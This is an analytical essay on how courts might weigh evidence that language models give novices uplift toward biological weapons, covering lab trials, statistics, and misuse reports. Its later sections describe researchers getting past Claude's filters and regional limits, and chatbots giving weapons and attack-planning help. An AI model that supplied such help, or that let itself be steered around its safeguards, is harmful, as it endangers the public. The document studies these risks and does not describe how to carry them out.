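The researchers devised the next analysis only after the trial. Because few people completed the harder tasks, they fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks, assuming that AI's effect on one is evidence about its effect on the others. The model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that, under the model, has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5 per cent. For completing the three core tasks, the estimated multiplier is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

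These are the most favourable overall figures a state could take from the trial, but an 85 per cent chance of some benefit includes benefits too small to matter. The researchers also chose the method after they knew that their main test had found nothing. Active Site's public summary gives a best estimate of between 0.69 and 2.4 for the average novice. That range comes from the pooled analysis, but someone who read only the summary could easily mistake it for the result of the main test.

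The researchers also looked at how far each participant got. They divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed every step except the final step of assembling DNA. For each task, they estimated a chance of between 81 and 96 per cent that models helped people to progress further. This analysis was also exploratory. But on a simpler measure of partial success, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the model group was ahead on every task except producing the virus.

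The researchers argue that someone who reaches the later steps is more likely to finish eventually, and that eight weeks may have been too short to see it. That is reasonable, especially since a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. But an unfinished virus harms nobody, so under *Brown* a state would be asking a court to infer a final success that the researchers looked for and did not find.

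A cross-examiner would also ask about two changes to the rules. On the second day, the researchers eased the requirement for moving on from the warm-up because so few people had met it. After the trial ended, they lowered the threshold for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They made the second change before they knew who had used models, so they could not have chosen it to favor either group.

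### Wrong advice as well as clumsy hands

One explanation for the result is that the models gave good advice but participants lacked the skill to follow it. Some of the trial's data fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because videos show the technique. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models lost confidence in them, while those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped. The heaviest users of the models did no better at growing cells than the lightest users.

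Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation against the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The paper, a joint effort by SecureBio and RAND published in November, concentrates on one decision in the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a method for joining them. They could make this choice entirely on a computer, so a language model should have helped.

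Sixty of the 77 people with models got as far as requesting materials, and the original data recorded 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and their notebooks showed that they went on to use the wrong ones. The original data had made the models appear to have done well at this step, and since only 12 people completed the task, the problem had seemed to be poor laboratory technique.

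Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted people by what they used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

The new count changes the explanation for the low success rate but not the trial's result. About half of the people who began this task failed before their manual skill could make any difference. Manual skill still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach also failed. As Rodriguez and colleagues recognise, 41 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the success rate the others would have had with a workable approach, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

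If all 60 people had started with a correct approach and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task. That is 32 per cent of the 77, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group, and would give a risk ratio of about 1.8 instead of the trial's 0.9. This rough estimate is an optimistic upper figure for one of the three tasks.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, and they cope much better with badly written prompts. This is important evidence that the trial understates what novices could do with a current model. But the evidence concerns the models' answers, and novices using a 2026 model might still misread its advice, stop asking too early or contaminate their cells. Only another trial can show how often. A state could therefore use the reanalysis to support a forecast of greater uplift, but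 not to demonstrate it.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as knowing by sight when cells are healthy. Many people who doubt that chatbots can help make weapons base their doubt on the importance of tacit knowledge. If laboratory work depends mostly on skills that no text can convey, even perfect instructions from a model will not get a beginner very far. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly start from the view that skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

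Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. They arrange them along a scale:

- Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes, take days to learn with supervision and weeks without.
- Carrying out a procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, and so does recognising common failures.
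- Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

They consider the last of these a genuine barrier, and think it is often what the literature on tacit knowledge is really about. But they also think the simplest routes to harm need only basic skills, and that biosecurity experts rely too much on inexperience to keep people out. They point to the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences that American students earned in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an international contest in engineering organisms.

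Many people can learn these skills, but most of those who did had teachers. A court would need to know whether a model can take the teacher's place for a beginner working alone. The laboratory trials give more direct evidence on this. In Anthropic's pilot, people with only the internet did well, which led the company to suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less than many believe. The Active Site trial included growing cells partly to test tacit skill, since scientists usually learn it from a mentor, and 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded without one. Most people failed the harder tasks, but the transcripts show that many of them failed the DNA task because of a wrong choice in planning.

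However, only about one participant in 17 completed all three core tasks, even though somebody else had equipped the laboratory. Several moderately difficult steps can add up to a strong barrier. In the reanalysis, too, most of the people who had chosen correctly failed at the bench. The trials suggest that basic hand skills are a weaker barrier than sceptics have supposed, but that beginners still find it hard to do every step right in succession, with or without a model.

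If the skill barrier is low, an attack by an amateur is more plausible, which helps a state show an actual problem. But beginners can then also get over the barrier with a search engine and some videos, as most of those who tried to grow cells did, so the model adds less and the direct causal link is weaker. A state's case is strongest if the barrier is high for people without a model and low for people with one, which none of the three trials found.

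### Novices or experts

The trials so far have mostly tested whether a novice can do what only a trained person could do before. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a 2026 essay on the Active Site result, argues that novices are the wrong group to watch, because trained people can judge a model's answers and so will get dangerous help from it well before novices do. By the time a trial detects uplift in novices, experts may have had it for years. The greatest concern, according to the essay, is people with some training who lack one skill or piece of knowledge, because a model can fill that gap.

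Some evidence suggests that uplift depends on how much the user already knows. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, though not significantly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes this as possible. The Active Site researchers found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of models on the task of growing cells, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner, so the result provides little evidence about experts.

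A commenter on the essay answered with a calculation that assumed one person in a million would kill millions of others if they could. That would mean 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 Americans with doctorates in biology. On these invented figures, dangerous novices outnumber dangerous experts by 1,500 to one, so an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk.

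That ratio is less decisive than it looks, because a novice's chance of success may be practically zero, and multiplying it would still leave it near zero. The essayist replied that experts who intend harm do exist, and that each attempt by one of them would do more damage. The disagreement is largely about how many people have both the training and the intention, and neither side has figures for that.

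Testing experts is also harder because two of them may be separated by 20 years of practice, whereas novices are similar enough that random assignment produces comparable groups even in a moderately sized trial. The essay proposes a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the internet alone and a matched task with a model as well, and half of them start with the model. Researchers then compare each expert's two results, so differences between experts no longer matter. The matching is the weak point, because the estimate will be off if the second task is slightly easier or if something learned from a model in the first task helps in the second. Varying the order balances out the first problem but only part of the second. Another commenter thought that 100 experts would be enough for ordinary random assignment.

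The choice of study participants also affects which law a state can defend with the results. Proof of uplift among experts would do little to support a law that its sponsors defended as keeping weapons from amateurs. It would better support a restriction on the detailed technical help that trained biologists ask for, but that restriction would fall mostly on scientists with legitimate reasons to ask, so the state would have more trouble showing that it was narrowly tailored.

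The essay also objects that participants, who earned an hourly wage, were unlikely to be as motivated as someone who wants to cause a massacre. It recommends a bonus, overlooking the one the trial paid for completing the study. It also notes that an attacker could write to professors under a pretext or ask for help on a forum, which neither group was allowed to do. The essay suggests giving both groups every realistic tool and giving one of them a model as well. This would keep the comparison fair and make the baseline more like real life, but it might reduce the measured uplift if a helpful stranger on a forum can do some of what a model does.

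The essay points out that an attacker is more likely to download a model and retrain it than to get past the safeguards on Claude. A trial with a retrained model would better reflect that threat, but its result would depend heavily on how the researchers retrained the model.

### The cost and pace of laboratory trials

A co-author of the trial drew several lessons from it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The most awkward is that the trial was slow compared with the pace of model releases. Setting it up took four people more than a year, while developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the trial alone. By the time the result was published, they had already replaced the models it described, which are now well over a year old.

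METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, separately from any single release, to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are measuring anything real. If a trial found a problem, developers could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. This works only where a release is reversible, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR thinks that people who can run such a study well are the scarce resource and that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model costs little once the participants are there. A third group, limited to the best freely downloadable model, could therefore supply the baseline that *Alvarez* calls for, apparently at little extra cost.

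The modest cost of a trial partly answers Justice Alito's worry in *Brown* about evidence that nobody can realistically obtain. A state government can easily afford to test what novices can do at the bench, and a judge would probably ask why a state had passed a law without paying for such a trial. The worry still applies to evidence about what happens after the laboratory.

METR cautions that a trial tests a model and its users together, so if users are slow to learn, it will understate what the model could do for someone who had practised. For example, 40 per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work, although models can often give useful feedback on one. METR does not know whether trials like this one overstate or understate the real-world effect. It still takes the result as a reason to think the risk from mid-2025 models was lower than most experts had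 inferred from benchmarks, and several people lowered their estimates somewhat.

The trial also roughly established how well novices do without models, which experts had disagreed about. If a future trial found that models added, say, 15 percentage points to the success rate, this baseline would give policymakers a much better idea of what the number meant. MATS's *Active Site*, which describes a research placement with the group, already refers to data from a 2026 study.

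METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to build.

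## What small samples and null results can establish

Before a court treats a null result as evidence that models do not help, it needs to know how large an effect the trial could have detected. In the Active Site laboratory trial, four people with language models completed all three core tasks, against five in an equally large group with only the internet, and the researchers reported a null result. If ten people with models had succeeded, their success rate would have been double the internet group's, but the researchers would still have reported a null result because the difference would not have been statistically significant (P ≈ 0.17).

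### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study of a given size detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, which leaves a one-in-five risk of missing a real effect of that size. For a laboratory trial, the calculation starts from the success rate without an AI model, which was 6.6 per cent in Active Site's trial. A model that doubled this rate would raise it by 6.6 percentage points, to 13.2 per cent.

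The steps below calculate the power of a trial with 76 people in each group. They use the normal approximation, which treats chance variation in the difference between the groups as following a bell curve.

1. If the model made no difference, both groups would have the same success rate. Taking the average of the two rates, 9.9 per cent, the difference between the groups would vary by chance with a standard error of √(2 × 0.099 × 0.901 / 76), or about 4.8 points.
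2. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level counts a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Here that means about 9.5 points.
3. If the model really doubled the success rate, the observed difference would vary around 6.6 points, again with a standard error of about 4.8. The 9.5-point threshold is 0.6 standard errors above 6.6, and about 27 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

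A trial of this size would therefore miss a true doubling almost three times out of four. To find the group size that gives 80 per cent power, researchers turn the calculation around:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 317

The 0.84 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 80 per cent power. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 320 people per group, or 640 in all.

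Active Site's planners expected success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, also roughly a doubling, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90 per cent power with a one-sided test. The study had less power than planned because the tasks were much harder than expected, and power depends on the gap in percentage points as well as on the ratio. The table shows how much the baseline matters, using a two-sided 5 per cent test and 80 per cent power.

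| Success without a model | Success with a model | Risk ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 33% | 5 | 35 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% | 3.3 | 85 |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 | 70 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | 320 |
| 6.6% | 8.25% | 1.25 | 4,000 |
| 55.3% | 69.1% | 1.25 | 190 |

The second row shows the 15-point gain that METR used as an example of a worrying future result. A trial only slightly larger than Active Site's could detect it. The last two rows have the same ratio, but the final row's baseline is the rate at which people grew cells without a model. Differences are much easier to detect on tasks that about half of people complete, which is one reason the trial's best evidence of uplift came from growing cells.

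Few uplift studies are large enough to detect modest effects on rare successes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies in biology, software, medicine and other fields. The median study had 110 participants. With two groups of 55, a study of that size would have about a 21 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

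Low power also distorts positive results. If five people in a group of 76 succeed without a model, at least 13 of 76 must succeed with one for the difference to be significant, which is 2.6 times as many. If the true ratio is 2, a trial of this size will either miss the effect or exaggerate it. A state that relied on a single small trial with a striking result would probably overstate the effect, even if the researchers had done everything properly.

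### What the interval rules out

Once a trial is finished, its confidence interval is more informative than its power calculation, because the interval uses the actual counts rather than what the trial was likely to find. Active Site's 95 per cent interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. It excludes a tripling of the success rate and a cut to a fifth, but it is compatible with a halving, no effect, a doubling, and the ratio of 2.15 that the researchers had planned for. If the baseline is 6.6 per cent, the interval corresponds to success rates of about 1.6 to 17 per cent with a model. The baseline is uncertain too, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of 2.8 to 14.5 per cent.

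Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* concludes "with some confidence" that the models did not have a large effect, and adds that only a larger sample could determine the size of the effect precisely. This conclusion is fair if "large" means more than about 2.6 times.

A doubling is just inside the interval. If models exactly doubled the success rate, a result at least as unfavourable to them as four successes with models against five without would occur about 7 times in 100. This is some evidence against a doubling, though it falls short of the usual 5 per cent standard.

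This calculation could help a developer more than the null result itself. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests to support a claim that a model is safe. Researchers first set the range of effects too small to matter, then have to show that the true effect lies inside it. If Active Site had set its upper limit at a tripling, the trial would have ruled out anything larger, but it would have narrowly failed to do so if the limit were a doubling. Nobody set a limit in advance, so either side could now choose the one that suits its case.

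Small trials in which nobody succeeds are less informative than they look. None of the 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol. If the true success rate were 22 per cent, all 12 would still fail about one time in 20. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of about one in five, which would be very alarming for a real weapon.

### Choices that change the p-value

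Researchers also influence whether a result is significant through the way they set up the test. Active Site's one-sided test lowered the threshold for significance from 9.5 points to about 8, and raised the power to detect a doubling from 27 to 39 per cent. The researchers' own calculation in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is similar. It gives 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 per cent for an odds ratio of 3. (At this baseline an odds ratio of 2 is a risk ratio of about 1.9.)

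There is a good argument for a one-sided test here, since a state cares only whether models help attackers. But a one-sided test doubles the chance of falsely finding that they do, from 2.5 to 5 per cent. Because that error favours the state, a developer would insist on a two-sided test.

If a model has no effect and researchers run four independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. A Bonferroni correction for the four outcomes reduces that risk, but with 76 people per group it also lowers the power to detect a doubling on any one task with a 6.6 per cent baseline from 27 to about 13 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected p-values, because a strict correction can hide a real danger.

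Researchers can't correct for multiple comparisons when they choose an analysis after seeing the data, because nobody knows how many other analyses they would have tried if the data had looked different. This is the main weakness of Active Site's pooled estimate, a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task. But Active Site compared four versions of its statistical model, chose the one that best predicted held-back data, and reported that the others gave broadly similar pooled estimates. It also published its code. These steps make it unlikely that the 1.42 figure depends on one convenient version of the model.

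Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the Los Alamos pilot, the risk ratio on the first attempt was 3, but with only five people in each group the p-value is 0.52 on a two-sided exact test. In a hypothetical trial with 10,000 people per group, if 660 succeeded without a model and 750 with one, the p-value would be 0.013, which most journals would call significant, but the risk ratio would be only 1.14. A judge who remembered the small effects in *Brown* might discount the second trial despite its low p-value, and neither trial would settle much without an argument about how much uplift is enough to matter.

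Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio of uplift as the main measure. When nobody succeeds without a model, they suggest treating the ratio as infinite and giving the case the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense for a developer deciding what to investigate further. But the ratio is fragile evidence, because one success among 76 people with a model and none among 76 without it would make it infinite, and chance could easily explain that difference.

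### The doubled-risk rule

Courts have long used risk ratios in lawsuits over toxic products, where they distinguish general causation (whether a substance can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused the disease in a particular person). *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual written for judges, explains that epidemiology mainly addresses general causation.

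Some courts use the risk ratio to infer the cause of one person's illness from data about a group. Suppose that 10 per 1,000 people fall ill without exposure to a chemical and 25 per 1,000 fall ill with it. The risk ratio (RR) is 2.5, and 15 of the 25 cases among exposed people would not have occurred without the exposure. The share of cases attributable to the exposure is (RR − 1) / RR, here 60 per cent. At a ratio of 2, the share is half. A plaintiff in a civil suit has to show that the chemical more likely than not caused the illness, so a ratio above 2 seems to be sufficient proof.

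Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a post on a lawyer's blog, lists decisions on the point. In *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), a federal court in New York excluded expert testimony on causation and noted that epidemiological evidence must show a ratio greater than two to be sufficient. In *Norris v. Baxter Healthcare* (2005), a federal appeals court discussed the requirement without deciding whether it applied.

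The rule has a known problem with exposures that bring a disease on sooner. If everyone in a group would eventually have fallen ill, the final risk ratio is 1 and the attributable share is zero, even though the chemical affected every case. The judges' manual treats earlier onset as a reason not to rely on the doubled-risk calculation. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes this, because epidemiologists can calculate separate ratios for particular periods after exposure. The same problem could arise with language models. In the trial, participants with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a count of successes by the end leaves out most of that benefit.

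For Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.42, the formula gives 0.42 / 1.42, or about 30 per cent. For the ratio of 2.53 from Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, it gives 1.53 / 2.53, or about 60 per cent. A state's argument that the second result passes the test courts use for toxic products would fail, for reasons that have little to do with the size of the numbers.

The 2.53 is a ratio of average marks, not of numbers of cases, so the 60 per cent would be the share of participants' marks due to the model. That share also depends on the marking scheme. If extra easy marks lowered the ratio from 2.5 to 1.75, the "attributable share" would fall from 60 to 43 per cent, below the courts' threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer ratios partly because ratios have no units and so seem comparable across studies, but how well ratios of marks can be compared depends on how similar the marking schemes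 are.

The 1.42 at least concerns events, since people either completed a laboratory task or did not. Here the 30 per cent would be the share of successes among people with models that would not have happened without the models. But that share would be 62 per cent at the upper end of the credible interval, and at the lower end models would have prevented successes. More importantly, the successes were harmless laboratory tasks. To attribute 30 per cent of attacks to models, a state would have to assume that models raise the number of attacks in the same proportion as the number of completed tasks, and no trial provides evidence for that.

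The doubled-risk rule also helps courts decide who should pay for a plaintiff's existing illness, a question that a speech case does not raise. A state defending a preventive law has no particular attack to explain, so it needs general causation and a forecast, and it could reasonably want to prevent 30 per cent of a catastrophic harm. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes a similar contrast that Judge Jack Weinstein drew in the 1980s between an agency, which may restrict a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", and a court deciding an injury claim, which needs a probability above 50 per cent. A law restricting a model's answers has a similar purpose to the agency's rule, but strict scrutiny does not let the state act on a low probability as the agency can.

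A randomized trial can provide strong evidence of general causation for the task it measured. If an attack occurred, a prosecutor trying to prove that a model had made it possible would have to show specific causation, and would need the attacker's records far more than any risk ratio.

### Standards for running and reporting the trials

Researchers have published several sets of advice on uplift trials, but none has the standing of the rules for drug trials. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of uplift studies and benchmarks for general-purpose AI (GPAI). RAND wrote it partly for companies that must evaluate their models under the European Union's AI Act.

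*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark evaluations. For example, developers should say what score would show that a model has a dangerous ability and when they chose that score. For human uplift studies, the paper offers only preliminary guidance in an appendix, based on interviews with people who had run them. The appendix recommends that researchers state what their study had enough power to show, especially if it was small, and describe how they recruited participants, what training in AI those people had, which safeguards were on, and how they kept the comparison group away from AI. Many interviewees considered written planning tasks highly dubious stand-ins for real threats, a serious criticism of the trials that have produced most of the positive results.

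The most demanding proposal is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026). Its 33 guidelines include registering the plan in advance, choosing one primary outcome, and reporting effect sizes with intervals. The paper also recommends a threshold of P < 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than usual, because early mistakes in a young field can set bad precedents. Active Site's best p-values for growing cells, 0.02 and 0.025, are four and five times that threshold. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following their guidelines produces better research.

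Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they keep the usual 5 per cent significance threshold but want at least 95 per cent power. The two proposals require similar sample sizes to detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent, but a trial that met both standards would have to be much larger.

| Standard | Significance threshold | Power | People needed per group |
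|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 0.05 | 80% | 320 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.05 | 95% | 530 |
| Kelly and colleagues, at the usual power | 0.005 | 80% | 540 |
| Both | 0.005 | 95% | 810 |

Vaccaro and colleagues would apply their standard to the smallest effect that matters for safety, and they give a fivefold increase as an example. Detecting that would take about 56 people per group, so the Active Site trial was large enough by their example. Whether a trial is too small therefore depends on a judgment about how much uplift is tolerable, which can't be derived from statistics. A legislature could make that judgment, and if it named a figure before anyone saw the results, the state would be much better able to explain what a trial had shown.

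A trial can miss an effect for reasons other than sample size. People in the comparison group may use AI anyway, which makes the groups more alike. Four of Active Site's 76 internet-only participants admitted to occasional use, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that researchers have to restrict the routes participants can take in order to study anything at all, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others. Adding participants would not solve that problem.

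Some results also never become public. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial concerns. A judge who counted the published null results would not know what the unpublished studies had found.

### Two readings of a null result

A developer challenging the law would argue that the largest laboratory trial looked for a causal link and did not find one, so the state, which has to prove the link, loses. The state would reply that the trial had only a 27 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, so its null result means very little. The state could add that more people with models than without them succeeded on four of the five individual tasks.

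The state is right that a trial with so little power cannot show that models do not help novices. The trial is therefore weak evidence for the developer, but it still does not support the state's case. Under *Brown*, the government bears the risk of uncertainty, so an uninformative study leaves it without the proof it needs, and the developer wins without having to show that the models are harmless.

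The argument about statistical power would help a state more under intermediate scrutiny, where judges give legislators some room to predict. A state with other substantial evidence of danger could use the power calculation to explain why one null result did not contradict its forecast. Under strict scrutiny, it could use the calculation to explain why the null result did not contradict a positive study with greater power, but it would first need such a study.

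This allocation of the burden affects who has a reason to pay for better trials. A developer can benefit from a small trial with a null result and has less reason to fund a larger one that might find an effect, while a state gains only from a trial big enough to detect the effect it fears. A trial with 640 people would cost roughly $8 million at the Active Site trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant, and probably less, since METR thinks most of the costs are fixed.

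## Misuse in the real world, past attacks and risk models

Even a laboratory trial with 640 people would end well before anyone made a weapon. If a court defines the problem as attacks, the state also needs evidence of what people outside experiments have done with language models and with dangerous agents, and it has to connect that evidence to the trials.

### Five biology cases at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of misuse comes from the AI developer Anthropic, whose *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to fake dating apps. Five cases involve scientists who used Claude for biological research that could support a weapon. Anthropic believes no company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

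| Case | The research | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering a mosquito-borne virus so that it spreads better and evades immunity, at a military institute | Filters blocked the grant application; Claude later edited research write-ups |
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing over several weeks, by older and weaker models |
| 3 | How relatives of the smallpox virus disable immune defences | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
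| 4 | A catalogue of animal venoms and software to optimise them, mainly for new medicines | Helped to build both |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins by computer for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports, which the user asked it to keep vague |

Anthropic observed messages, account details and how users reached its models, and it inferred some of the rest. It concluded from the first group's later research write-ups that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It concluded from the labels on the second researcher's data that the group probably had the virus in its laboratory.

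Anthropic did not conclude that anyone was building a weapon. It calls the people involved working scientists, does not assert that they intended harm, and reports no weapon or injury. In its view, the cases show that state-linked researchers routinely get around its controls, but not that a biological attack with Claude's help is close at hand. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

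The same publication provides stronger evidence in a case about conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired one. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic could trace Claude's help to a physical weapon, which it could not do in any of the biology cases.

In the biology cases, Anthropic banned accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden users' locations. It shared findings from the first case with governments and other AI companies. The operator in that case was back within days. Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for evading its regional limits, not for the biology.

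Two of the cases bear directly on the causal link *Alvarez* requires between a restriction and the harm it prevents, and they point in opposite directions. In the first, the platform sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. A developer would warn a court about this kind of substitution. In the second, Claude's filters confined the researcher to older models, which Anthropic estimates gave limited help, much less than a stronger model would have. A state could cite this as a restriction that worked, but it would be relying on a company's estimate of its own safeguards, with no comparison group.

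Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told the physician Céline Gounder in an interview that nobody could determine what relationship, if any, the research in these cases had to a state weapons programme. He would want to see publications, funding and other evidence about the country. Scientists who hide their location may be concealing a weapons project, or they may just want the best tools for their careers.

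Some coverage went further than the evidence. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, said that Anthropic had blocked five concerning chats, but its filters did not stop the grant application in the third case and let the work in the last two proceed largely unimpeded. Gounder also said the second researcher spent weeks trying to make bird flu better at spreading between people, whereas Anthropic described weeks of planning for a project in its very early phases. A state would do better to cite Anthropic's own account.

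These cases help a state show an actual problem, because they establish that trained researchers want this help and will deceive a company to get it. They provide no evidence about novices, who are the usual subject of uplift trials and proposed laws. Anthropic also understandably withheld the names of the institutions, countries and agents, so a developer's lawyers would have little to cross-examine. The cases don't prove a direct causal link, because there is no injury to trace back to a model.

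### Chatbot transcripts and criminal cases

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times story that the Malaysian newspaper reprinted in April, reports that a chatbot told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, how to plan a massacre. An AI company had hired him to test the chatbot before its release. Other scientists shared transcripts in which chatbots explained how to make and use biological weapons.

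This is red-teaming without a comparison group, and Relman was testing a product that the company could still change. To assess the transcripts, a court would need the full text, the model version and details of the safeguards in place.

Analysts at GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, noted that experts in the same coverage had urged caution. A viable weapon still takes specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated practical work. But the analysts thought a chatbot could help someone with a relevant background assemble public information into a coherent plan. The trials of written plans tested that claim, with mixed results.

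In a broader exercise, the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 models. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, summarises the results in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the West Point military academy. Fifteen models gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" toward making such a weapon or planning an attack. The comparison with public information is a baseline of sorts, which most red-teaming lacks, but the exercise examined what the models wrote, not what anyone managed to do with it. The result also suggests that users refused by one company may have several others to try.

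Criminal cases would be better evidence of harm, but the known ones involve other weapons. According to press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database, the FBI said that suspects in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had used an AI chat program to help plan it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives, and that a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. In CTC Sentinel, Bergen cites interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. The group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but none of that work involved weapons of mass destruction.

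These cases rebut the objection that violent people would not bother with a chatbot, but they do not show that the chatbot mattered. The attacker in Finland, for example, needed no technical help to use a knife. A state would probably have no prosecution for a chemical or biological plot to cite, so it would have to argue by analogy from bomb cases, and a judge applying *Playboy* might call that evidence anecdotal.

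Experts are more worried about future risk than present risk. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The figure combines the two answers, so it does not show how many see a problem now. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND study on preventing such attacks, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra wants stronger safeguards, but a developer would quote that remark to argue that the problem is still a conjecture.

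### How often people have tried, and where they failed

Terrorists pursued chemical and biological weapons long before chatbots existed. *Pick Your POICN* introduced a database of 517 events from 1990 to 2017 involving non-state actors and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes its successor at the University of Maryland, which runs to 2024 and holds 593 events. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those involved a biological agent, less than one a year worldwide. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has used a toxin, which is a poison produced by a living organism and cannot spread from person to person.

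Gupta and colleagues, who ran Amazon's trial of written plans, took the thresholds for most of their reliability test from the older database. They counted only plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent.

| Outcome | Chemical plots | Biological plots |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent intent to release an agent | 387 | 89 |
| Someone used an agent | 214 (55%) | 23 (26%) |
| 100 or more casualties | 11 (3%) | 0 |

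Four biological plots caused ten or more casualties, and none caused 100. Gupta and colleagues therefore used 4 per cent as an upper bound for the chance of mass casualties.

Zero out of 89 does not mean zero risk, just as it would not in a small trial where nobody succeeds. If every plot had a 3.3 per cent chance of causing 100 casualties, 89 plots would still produce no such attack about one time in 20. The calculation treats the plots as alike, although they differed, and it covers a period in which almost nobody had a capable language model.

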